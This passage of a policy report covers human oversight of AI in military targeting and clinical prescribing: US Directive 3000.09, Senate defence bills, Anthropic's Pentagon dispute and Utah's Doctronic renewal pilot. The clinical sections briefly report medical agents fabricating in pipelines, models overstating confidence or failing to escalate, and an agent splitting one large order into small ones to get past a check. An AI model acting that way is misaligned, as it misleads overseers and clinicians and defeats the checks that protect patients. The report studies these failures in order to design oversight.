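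This is the directive's most serious gap. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a House subcommittee has also turned its attention to AI used for planning operations, developing targets and recommending engagements.

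The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines. It binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations, or the use of autonomous weapons by police and border agencies.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

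The central rule is that both kinds of weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, criticised the department for carrying the phrase over from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

This rule requires weapons to be designed to allow human judgment, but it does not fix when anyone must exercise that judgment. People often take it to mean that a person must approve each strike, but a commander can exercise judgment hours before the weapon fires, by setting the type of target, the area and the time limit. The directive also sets out how weapons that select their own targets can be approved, which would make little sense if a person had to approve every engagement. When the department issued the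 current version, Michael Horowitz, a department official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

A reasonable argument for leaving the phrase vague is that a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles and a drone hunting for people in a town need very different amounts of human involvement, so a single rule would suit one of them badly. But the vagueness also means that an outsider cannot tell whether a given weapon complies.

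Other parts of the directive are easier to check. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. Its interface must clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, show the system's status, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The military services must certify that they have trained the operators. Tests must be realistic and include an adversary who adapts.

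These requirements do not guarantee the officer on the ridge enough time to decide, or any evidence that did not come through the agent. The directive sets no limit on how many engagements one person may supervise. By contrast, Utah's draft recognises that a clinician with too heavy a workload cannot review properly.

### The senior review and its exceptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding.

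At the first stage, reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and keeps the chance and consequences of failure low. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second stage, the developers must have shown that the weapon, its interface and the operators' training allow appropriate judgment in practice. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause failures. A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review.

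Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects such as missiles and drones;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

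The second and third exemptions suit cases where a person may be too slow to approve each shot, and neither covers a weapon that selects people as targets. The first exemption is the worrying one. It makes sense for a missile aimed at a ship that an officer has identified, but it also applies to a weapon whose software proposes all the targets, provided that a person makes the final selection. Whether that person has any real chance to reject a target could be decisive, but the senior review would never cover that question.

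The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not cover the design rule on human judgment, so a weapon rushed into service should still meet that rule, but fewer people outside the programme will have checked that it does.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026). It directs the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The Pentagon must then review the directive every year, according to CSIS.

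The update was due by 3 September. It was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated rather than replaced. The January 2023 text appears to be the latest published version.

A yearly review is a good idea, since the current text predates the AI agents now entering military use. The worry is what the Pentagon will treat as an unnecessary barrier. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks a rapid update would pose to US and allied forces. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce those risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Cuts to testing would be the easiest to miss, because the sentence about human judgment could stay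 the same even with less evidence that anyone can exercise it.

### The framework the Senate committee approved

Congress could write some of this into law, which would leave the Pentagon less discretion. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that most of the text comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, with substantial parts from another by Senator Mark Kelly.

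The draft kept "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It then listed what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators;
- a way to intervene or terminate;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people controlling it;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

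The records would be the biggest improvement for anyone who later has to judge whether oversight worked. If the agent's report on the ridge was wrong, investigators could see which intercept or video frame led to the error, and what the officer could have known. But records of the system's logic would not show how long the officer looked at the proposal, which a commander would also need to know.

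The draft would also write the directive's senior review into law and set up a repository for incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal a weakness before anyone is killed. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to verify that the systems work as expected, but Liang notes that the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

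The draft would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would also bar lethal force without appropriate human judgment. This second ban is weaker than it sounds because it depends on the same undefined word, "appropriate". Small Wars Journal overstates what the committee approved when it describes Kelly's amendment as blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Liang finds that the draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

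Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares several senators' proposals for stricter or more detailed tests. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that an AI system used to apply force makes no more errors than trained human operators. Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and have operators assess whether outputs comply with US and international law. Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review.

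Slotkin's test is appealing because it defines "safe" with a number. It would need to be applied carefully, since a system could match human operators on average and still do much worse in snow or in a crowded street. An average also doesn't show whether a person could have caught the errors. Just Security's main criticism is that none of the bills fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time, information and independence an operator needs. Kelly's bill comes closest, requiring commanders and operators to understand the weapon and the setting in which they use it.

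The committee did take up a related bill from Kelly and Republican Tom Cotton that would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects the skills its personnel need to keep.

### What the negotiators released

The committee sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. The House version required the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but it gave less detail and left more decisions to the department. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated from the two bills but did not list which AI provisions the negotiators had kept.

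The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is the same negotiated bill. Its first two titles, on procurement and research, include sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels and on data security for AI systems. None of their section headings matches the June framework, but the negotiators may still have kept it, because AI provisions can come much later in these bills. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, discusses an AI steering committee created by section 1535 of an earlier defence act. For now, a commander should treat the June framework as a committee's proposal and the 2023 directive as the working rule.

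### Intelligence analysts and surveillance

The directive does not cover an analyst who uses an agent to write an assessment, because a report is not a weapon. The analyst's main obligations come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis across the US intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. These standards predate AI agents but are well suited to work done with them. To meet them, an analyst must be able to tell which of an agent's statements came from an intercept and which the agent inferred.

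Under President Biden, National Security Memorandum 25 and its accompanying framework added rules specific to AI, including one that barred agencies from issuing analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers. The safeguards also included independent review, training and channels for whistleblowers. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* criticises the "sweeping discretion" agencies had to waive these safeguards and calls the memorandum's fate uncertain. A warning label is a fairly weak form of oversight because it leaves the checking to readers, who have less access to the sources than the analyst did.

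US surveillance law mostly regulates whose communications an agency may collect and search, and does much less to regulate how closely a person checks an AI system's conclusions about somebody. The Senate committee's draft would have gone further by banning the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law, though Liang found its protections less specific than those in other senators' bills. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, also points to the draft's privacy impact assessments. These would at least make someone consider the people being watched before an agency starts using a system.

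European law leaves AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes to national governments. The EU's AI Act excludes these systems, whether a public body or a private company uses them, so Article 14's duties on human oversight don't apply to a targeting agent. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose rather than its buyer, so a company that sells the same triage system to civilian hospitals and to an army's field hospitals still has to meet the Act's requirements.

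### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier's contract may add limits where the law sets few. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security, and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI.

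Anthropic argues that current models are not reliable enough to select and engage targets without a person. On surveillance, it argues that AI can assemble scattered data, much of it legal to obtain, into a detailed picture of someone's life, a capability that existing law did not anticipate. A supplier also knows things about its model's failures that a buyer may not.

The government refused any restrictions. Its strongest argument is that elected officials should decide on limits, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that the company will not alter it or cut it off during an operation.

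The courts have so far disagreed. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

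The majority's reasoning could extend to any company that keeps updating a model it supplies. If the concern is that a model might change during an operation, the department could ask for a fixed version that it runs itself. The dispute over permitted uses could then be settled separately. In that dispute, the government is right that the rules on lethal force should not depend on a private company, which could drop them next year. But allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and the Pentagon wrote the main rule on autonomous weapons and is now under orders to rewrite it. The department would therefore largely set its own limits. A statute would address both sides' concerns better than a contract.

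Both sides also argued mostly about what the military should not do with AI. According to another Just Security article, hardly anyone in the dispute asked what military AI should be designed to protect, and tools that could strengthen civilian protection remain underfunded.

### Meaningful human control and the UN talks

Many other countries prefer a different phrase to the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The main alternative is "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Its supporters want people to control individual attacks and to understand the weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what it will hit. CNAS (2023), a US defence think tank, calls the American phrase a centrepiece of the US position at the United Nations.

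It matters whether a policy requires human judgment or human control. US officials have argued that the two differ, since an operator may steer a weapon by hand and still use it thoughtlessly, while an automated weapon may carry out a commander's intentions more precisely. This is a fair point about steering, but it is less convincing when an officer sends a weapon into a valley to look for a type of truck. If a farmer drives the same model into the valley an hour later, he is in danger even though the officer's earlier judgment was sound. Being able to see him and call off the weapon would help. Supporters of meaningful human control would insist on something like this, but they have not agreed on how close the supervision must be, so their phrase is not yet a test that an engineer could apply either.

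No treaty specific to autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their expert group had a mandate to draw up elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a text that most other states support. The UN General Assembly votes by majority and has repeatedly called for action, with 166 states in favour in December 2024, but its resolutions are not binding.

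Nuclear weapons are the one area where rival states have readily agreed on the principle of human control. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use them, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same for the United States and China. These are political statements and provide no means of inspecting any country's software.

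They also concern the decision to launch, as the Senate committee's ban does. Gillibrand wanted to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning depends on whatever system judged that the warning was real. If an AI system had filtered the radar data and ranked the options, the president would still make the decision, but would have little chance of noticing an error in the filtering or ranking.

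On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" to pursue during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure would be the hardest for armed forces to accept, because an enemy could use a report of how a targeting system failed to make it fail again. They could still share incident reports with a cleared inspector, or with allies who use the same system.

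## Deciding which decisions a person keeps

Utah's draft law sorts clinical AI into three classes, and the Pentagon's directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. Neither covers how a particular clinic or headquarters should divide a job between a person and an agent. One prescription involves a dozen small decisions. A doctor who made all of them would gain nothing from the agent, so the clinic has to work out which ones she should keep.

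### Splitting the work into steps

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree. For example, the clinic's agent might read the record unaided, list the drug interactions it finds, propose two antibiotics, and leave the doctor to choose one and send the order.

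The model refined an older scale of ten levels, which ran from a machine that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores its operator. STS Roundtable notes the criticism that a single scale can only represent cases where more automation means less human control. Automation often doesn't reduce control. For example, software that fetches every laboratory result gives the doctor more control, because she knows more when she chooses. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 framework, defines its five levels by the user's role instead. It also treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a hospital can buy a very capable agent and allow it only to draft.

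The four functions are more useful as a checklist than as a way to predict how well people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study complex process control, report that models of this kind have been little use for such predictions. A team still has to test how it divides work between people and AI with the people who will work under that arrangement.

One experiment supports leaving weapon release to the pilot. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified the target under partial automation, while the pilot controlled weapon release. Tracking errors were higher under manual control than under partial or full automation, and responses to a monitoring task were faster under partial automation than under full automation. The paper concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release because they perform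 better that way. This support is modest, since responding faster to a monitoring task is different from noticing that the computer has picked the wrong target.

### Five questions for each step

A team can start by listing every step the agent takes, including those nobody thinks of as decisions, such as choosing which records to open and when to stop looking. It can then ask five questions about each step.

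- Can anyone undo it, and for how long? The clinic can cancel an order until the patient takes the first tablet. A person's check is most useful just before undoing becomes difficult.
- How much time is there? If nobody can understand the case before the action has to happen, approval is a formality, and people have to make the decision earlier as a rule.
- Can a person check the output without redoing the work? A doctor can check a dose calculation in seconds. She can check the claim that nothing in 400 pages of records rules out the drug only by reading 400 pages.
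- Does the step involve a value judgement that varies from case to case? If so, it belongs to the patient, the doctor or the commander.
- Who answers for the result? That person needs the power to refuse it, or at least to limit the agent.

When checking an agent's work takes as long as doing the work, reviewers either lose all the time the agent saved or stop checking properly. The agent can make checking faster by linking each statement to the line in the record that supports it, but these links don't reveal what the agent left out.

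The answers can also conflict, as when a step is irreversible and leaves no time for review. The team should then try to change the step before assigning it. For example, if a pharmacy dispenses 30 days of tablets instead of 90, a wrong renewal is easier to correct. If the team can't change the step, it has to compare the harm from the agent's errors with the harm from acting too late.

A simpler method is to rate the risk of each use and match the oversight to it. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) puts a person in the loop for high or medium risk and on the loop for low risk, with a "human in command" who keeps ultimate authority in sensitive settings. One of its low-risk examples is an agent that processes reports of non-serious side effects in clinical trials and flags any that may be serious. But this agent takes the riskiest step in the job, which is deciding that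 a report isn't serious. Listing the steps would show this risk, which a single rating for the whole system can hide.

### When the agent takes many linked steps

Suppose an agent takes twenty steps and gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, about 18% of its runs will contain at least one error. Later steps can also hide an earlier mistake. If the agent opens the record of another patient with the same name, the allergy check, the dose and the order may all agree because they all rely on the wrong record. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari et al., 2026) cites research on medical agents that rarely made things up when working alone. When researchers connected them in a pipeline, the fabrication rate approached 14%, because early errors forced later agents to fabricate.

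More than 100 people from AI developers, governments, universities and civil society contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which accepts that nobody can approve every action in a long chain. It calls for structured human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also lists live monitoring, review in batches and AI-assisted oversight as tools. Developers can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

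Under the principle, each organisation decides where to place the points. One belongs after any step that all later steps depend on, such as identifying the patient, and another before any step that can't be undone. The limits should also apply to the whole chain, because otherwise an agent could get past a check on large orders by placing five small ones. The pharmacy's system should enforce the pause, so that the pause doesn't depend on the agent following its instructions. A second AI system can help check a long chain, but one built on the same model may miss the same errors.

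### An agent that renews prescriptions

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a health technology company, divides prescribing between an AI agent and people. The agent can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change a treatment. People decided in advance which drugs were safe enough to include. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes a list of about 190 common maintenance drugs, which excludes controlled substances, injections, short antibiotic courses and drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

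The agent questions the patient and reads a record of what pharmacies have dispensed. The record doesn't reliably show failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. A physician who approves the renewal from the same record won't reliably see these either. Drug Topics (2026) reports a similar objection about the blood-pressure drug lisinopril, which is that the pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure and the agent can't. The memo recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or accept a free video appointment, and that it record why any patients decline. The memo doesn't recommend making either compulsory, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

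The agent can do much of the analysis by following fixed rules. For three drugs that prevent clots, the memo proposes questions about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned procedures. If the patient answered "yes" to any of them, the case would go to a physician. A reviewer can check this step in seconds, but only against the patient's own answers.

Renewing a prescription involves two decisions. The first is whether the patient should go without the drug next month, which the agent can reasonably decide for a stable patient on a low-risk drug. The second is whether the patient should still be taking the drug. A physician should keep that decision because it can depend on how the illness has changed and which side effects the patient will put up with. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) rightly warns that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay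 on outdated treatment for months or years, and the American College of Physicians (2026) has also asked to keep physician oversight.

That doesn't require a physician at every refill. For the clot-preventing drugs, the memo proposes a 30-day first supply, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that. It would remove flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list. The memo also notes that doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Comparing the agent with an ideal doctor would therefore be unfair, although the memo acknowledges that a pharmacist who talks to the patient in person has information the agent lacks.

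The last step is sending the renewal to the pharmacy. Pharmacists can see that it came from an AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician, according to Healthesystems. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000, a physician reviews them afterwards.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. The state also agrees not to discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber. This is fair to a provider who made no decision, as long as patients can hold the company liable instead. According to the memo, Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.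 The memo proposed deleting the denial and lifting the cap for renewals.

In the first five months of Doctronic's prescription refill pilot in Utah, the AI agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The agent passed the other 28% to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommendation in about 6% of all cases. The sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and a disagreement doesn't show which side was wrong.

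### An agent that drafts assessments and courses of action

Suppose a headquarters wants to know whether a militia is about to attack a border town. An agent searches the intercepts, images and reports, drafts an assessment and proposes courses of action. There is less evidence here on how to split decisions between people and the agent. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan identify ten challenges for people supervising automated systems in networked warfare, and note that the US Defense Department saw its poor understanding of human decision-making as a significant barrier. The split below follows from the five questions, so a headquarters would need to test it.

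| Step | What the agent does | What a person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Searches, translates and sorts reports | An analyst sets the question, picks the sources and repeats some searches |
| Analysing | Links each statement to its source and lists explanations that fit | The analyst judges the sources and how confident to be |
| Choosing | Works out routes, fuel and timings for each option | The commander sets the acceptable risks, adds or rejects options and chooses |
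| Acting | Formats and routes the document | The analyst releases the assessment, and the commander gives any order |

An analyst can check a quotation against its intercept in seconds, but omissions are much harder to notice. If the agent leaves out the one report that the militia's trucks were carrying grain, the draft will contain no sign of it. The analyst should therefore repeat some searches, preferably before reading the draft. Repeating them for every question would use up much of the time the agent saves, so the analyst should do so only for assessments that could lead to the use of force.

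The agent can also narrow the commander's final choice by leaving out options. If it offers three ways to strike the trucks and never mentions waiting, the commander chooses how to strike but not whether to strike now. A missing option is easier to notice if the commander states the aims and limits before seeing the list. The assessment needs its own check before release, even though it harms no one directly, because a minister who has read a mistaken draft won't forget it when the analyst withdraws it.

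### Checking that the people have time

A split that looks sensible can still give people more work than they can do. Reviewing 240 outputs at two minutes each fills an eight-hour shift, with no time for breaks, phone calls or difficult cases. If the agent produces 600 outputs a day, the clinic needs two and a half reviewers. Otherwise it must review only some of the outputs or give the agent less autonomy, for example by restricting it to fewer drugs so that there is less to review. If the clinic does none of these, a single reviewer will have only 48 seconds for each output.

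*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) includes this check in its scale of autonomy. At the third level, a system may carry out low- and moderate-risk actions without continuous supervision, but the organisation must have enough capacity to handle the cases the system escalates.

Escalated cases can easily take more of physicians' time than reviewing an agent's recommendations. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests a day and, in the same proportions as the Utah pilot, makes recommendations on 720 and escalates 280. Reviewing the recommendations at two minutes each would take three physicians, and handling the escalated cases at ten minutes each would take almost six more. Ending review of the recommendations would therefore save only about a third of the physicians' time. The volume and times are invented, but a hospital that expects an agent to replace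 most of its reviewers should repeat the calculation with its own figures.

### Sending only some cases to a person

In selective review, a person checks only the outputs where a check is likely to be worth the effort. In a related method called learning to defer, software learns from past cases which ones the AI should decide and which it should hand to a person. The basic rule is to send each case to whichever of the two is expected to do less harm through errors.

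Let *p* be the chance that the agent gets a particular case wrong, *q* the chance that the person does, *C* the cost of an error and *t* the cost of the person's time. The case should go to the person if *qC* + *t* is less than *pC*. With selective review, *q* is the chance that an error remains after the person has checked the agent's output.

Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100 units and using the doctor's time as a loss of 1. For a routine prescription renewal, the agent is wrong 0.5% of the time and the doctor 1%. The expected loss is 0.5 with the agent and 2 with the doctor, so the agent should decide. For a patient with new kidney disease, the agent is wrong 4% of the time and the doctor still 1%. The expected loss is now 4 with the agent and still 2 with the doctor, so the doctor should decide. If wrongly renewing a drug does more harm than wrongly refusing it, the calculation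 should use a separate loss for each error.

The rule is sound, but the error rates it requires are hard to get. Hospitals rarely know how often a particular doctor errs on a particular kind of case, and that rate may change over a shift. The agent's estimate of its own error may be least accurate when it matters most. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite a study in which high-performing medical models often overstated their confidence or failed to escalate when they were uncertain. An enemy can also learn which cases a targeting agent treats as routine and imitate them.

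People should also check a random sample of the cases the rule doesn't send them, to find out what it misses. The sample needs a fixed minimum size because on a busy day the doctor's time is scarcer, so *t* rises and the rule sends fewer cases for review just when staff are tired. Choosing *C* is a value judgement, so someone accountable should set it openly instead of leaving it at the vendor's default.

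### What hospitals were doing in late 2025

Most hospitals seem to have avoided these choices by keeping a person in every decision. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States by video between August and December 2025, including developers, people who introduce AI into hospitals, and clinicians who use it. The researchers chose some participants for their roles and found others through referrals. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The team coded the transcripts for recurring themes, with two researchers independently coding a subset, and based its conclusions on those themes.

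The study found "near-total human oversight". Nearly every participant said current systems needed it, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions, and one called them "0% autonomous". The reasons included the systems' errors, liability and regulation. Agents had done best at documentation, billing and insurance approvals. One participant described an assistant for programming brain stimulators that cut a clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five. The clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

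Twenty interviews are too few to measure how common such review is, and many of the participants were researchers rather than practising clinicians. The interviews also ended before Utah announced its renewal pilot. Most importantly, they show only that a person was present, not that the person's review was meaningful. Another participant thought verification was "probably a bigger bottleneck than generation". If so, keeping a person in every decision will become harder as agents produce more.

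### Handing a decision over entirely

Requiring a person's approval may sometimes do more harm than good. A missile travelling at 700 metres per second covers its last two kilometres to a ship in under three seconds. No officer can read a display, understand it and approve a shot in that time, so compulsory approval would leave the ship undefended. But this applies only to the final seconds. Officers can still decide, hours earlier, what limits to set on automatic fire, and they can question the identity of an aircraft that has been on the radar for ten minutes.

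A shortage of doctors is a different reason to let an AI agent make a decision. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties lack primary care physicians in at least some areas, and the state's memo cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. For someone who would otherwise stop taking their tablets, even a mediocre agent could be an improvement. But the proposal also says Doctronic has more than 100 physicians in Utah who offer video visits for $39, so many of the patients who can reach the agent can also reach a doctor. The argument is much stronger where nobody can staff or afford such a service.

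The argument from accuracy will matter more as agents improve, because reviewing a very accurate agent can introduce more errors than it prevents. Anyone who still favors review in that case has to justify the additional injuries to patients. But the argument needs evidence about errors, because agreement with clinicians can't show that the AI is better than they are. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Utah's Department of Commerce was impressed by Doctronic's study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's performance in 36.1% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show how often they preferred the clinician's.

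A company or a commander can be accountable for an AI system's decisions without approving each one, as long as the law lets injured people bring claims against them. The usual argument for keeping decisions with people, that someone must be accountable, is therefore insufficient. Only the argument that a person must choose every killing holds however few errors the system makes.

Contestability requires more, because someone affected by a decision must be able to challenge it and have a person reconsider it. A patient whom the agent refuses can see a physician, and Doctronic must tell users how to complain to the state. Here the person is needed only after the decision, so the AI can still make it. But people killed in a strike can't appeal, and travellers can't challenge a secret watch list they have never heard of. In cases like these, someone else has to contest the decision on their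 behalf before it takes effect.

Defenders of review also argue that in unfamiliar cases a person may notice something the agent's designers never expected, but this requires information the agent lacks and the time to use it. A doctor who sees only the dispensing record won't know that a patient is newly pregnant, and will renew her drug just as the agent would. A hospital can test whether reviewers do better than the agent by giving them a set of unusual cases on the screen they normally use. If they do, such cases should go to them, provided the system can recognise those cases. If they don't, the hospital should give reviewers better information or narrow what the agent handles.

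Even where full handover passes these tests, the organisation must be able to take the decision back. A clinic that has dismissed everyone who used to handle renewals can't switch off a faulty agent at short notice, even if its contract allows it.

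## Measuring whether an AI supports or replaces the decision-maker

Once a clinic has divided a job between a doctor and an agent, it has to find out whether the arrangement works. "The agent supports our doctors" is no use for this, because no result could show it to be false. The clinic needs claims that a trial or an audit could disprove, such as:

- Doctors who use the agent make fewer harmful prescribing errors than doctors who don't.
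- A doctor's review removes more harm from the agent's prescriptions than it adds.
- Doctors reject a wrong draft when other evidence within their reach shows that it is wrong.
- Doctors can still prescribe safely on a day when the agent is switched off.

The clinic should set a pass mark for each claim before it sees any results, since almost any result can look like support afterwards. An agent may well meet the mark for some claims and not others. For example, if a doctor signs every draft from a very good agent, prescriptions improve, but nobody is checking them.

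### Comparing the person, the AI and the pair

Testing the claims about errors takes three measurements on similar cases: how well the doctor does alone, how well the agent does alone, and how well they do together. The first and last are enough to show augmentation, but showing synergy takes all three.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows why the third measurement, the AI's accuracy on its own, matters. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the task was to classify photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. This is synergy, because the combination did better than either one alone. A vendor that tested people only with and without its product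 could advertise both results as improvements, even though the AI alone did better on the hotel reviews.

Where the law requires a human decision, augmentation may be the more practical measure, since using the AI alone isn't an option. Comparing against the AI alone is still useful because it shows how much the legal requirement improves or worsens decisions. But that comparison is hard to make because nobody can let an agent prescribe unsupervised just to test it.

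Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment for this situation in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*. The AI makes a recommendation in every case, but the decision-maker sees it only in randomly selected cases. They applied it to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a risk-scoring tool recommended either cash bail or release without payment.

The court could observe only one of the two kinds of mistake the judges could make. It finds out when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when a judge demands bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Doctors face it too, because a doctor who withholds a drug never learns how the patient would have done on it.

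Random assignment solves part of the problem because both groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. If judges who saw the tool's advice released more of these people, they must have wrongly demanded bail from correspondingly fewer. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference between the two groups' error rates without knowing either rate. For the tool alone, the design gives only a range, though the range can be narrow enough to be useful.

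In the trial's interim data, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often judges were wrong. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judges, largely because it recommended bail too often. A large language model also did worse, but that result is from 2024 and is a poor guide to how current models perform.

The design works only if the advice affects the outcome solely through the person's decision, so doctors in a similar trial would not be allowed to tell patients what the AI had recommended. It would be much harder to use for military strikes, because if an officer rejects a target, nobody may ever learn whether the position was hostile. An exercise in which the umpires know which positions are hostile avoids this problem but is less realistic.

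### What the meta-analyses found

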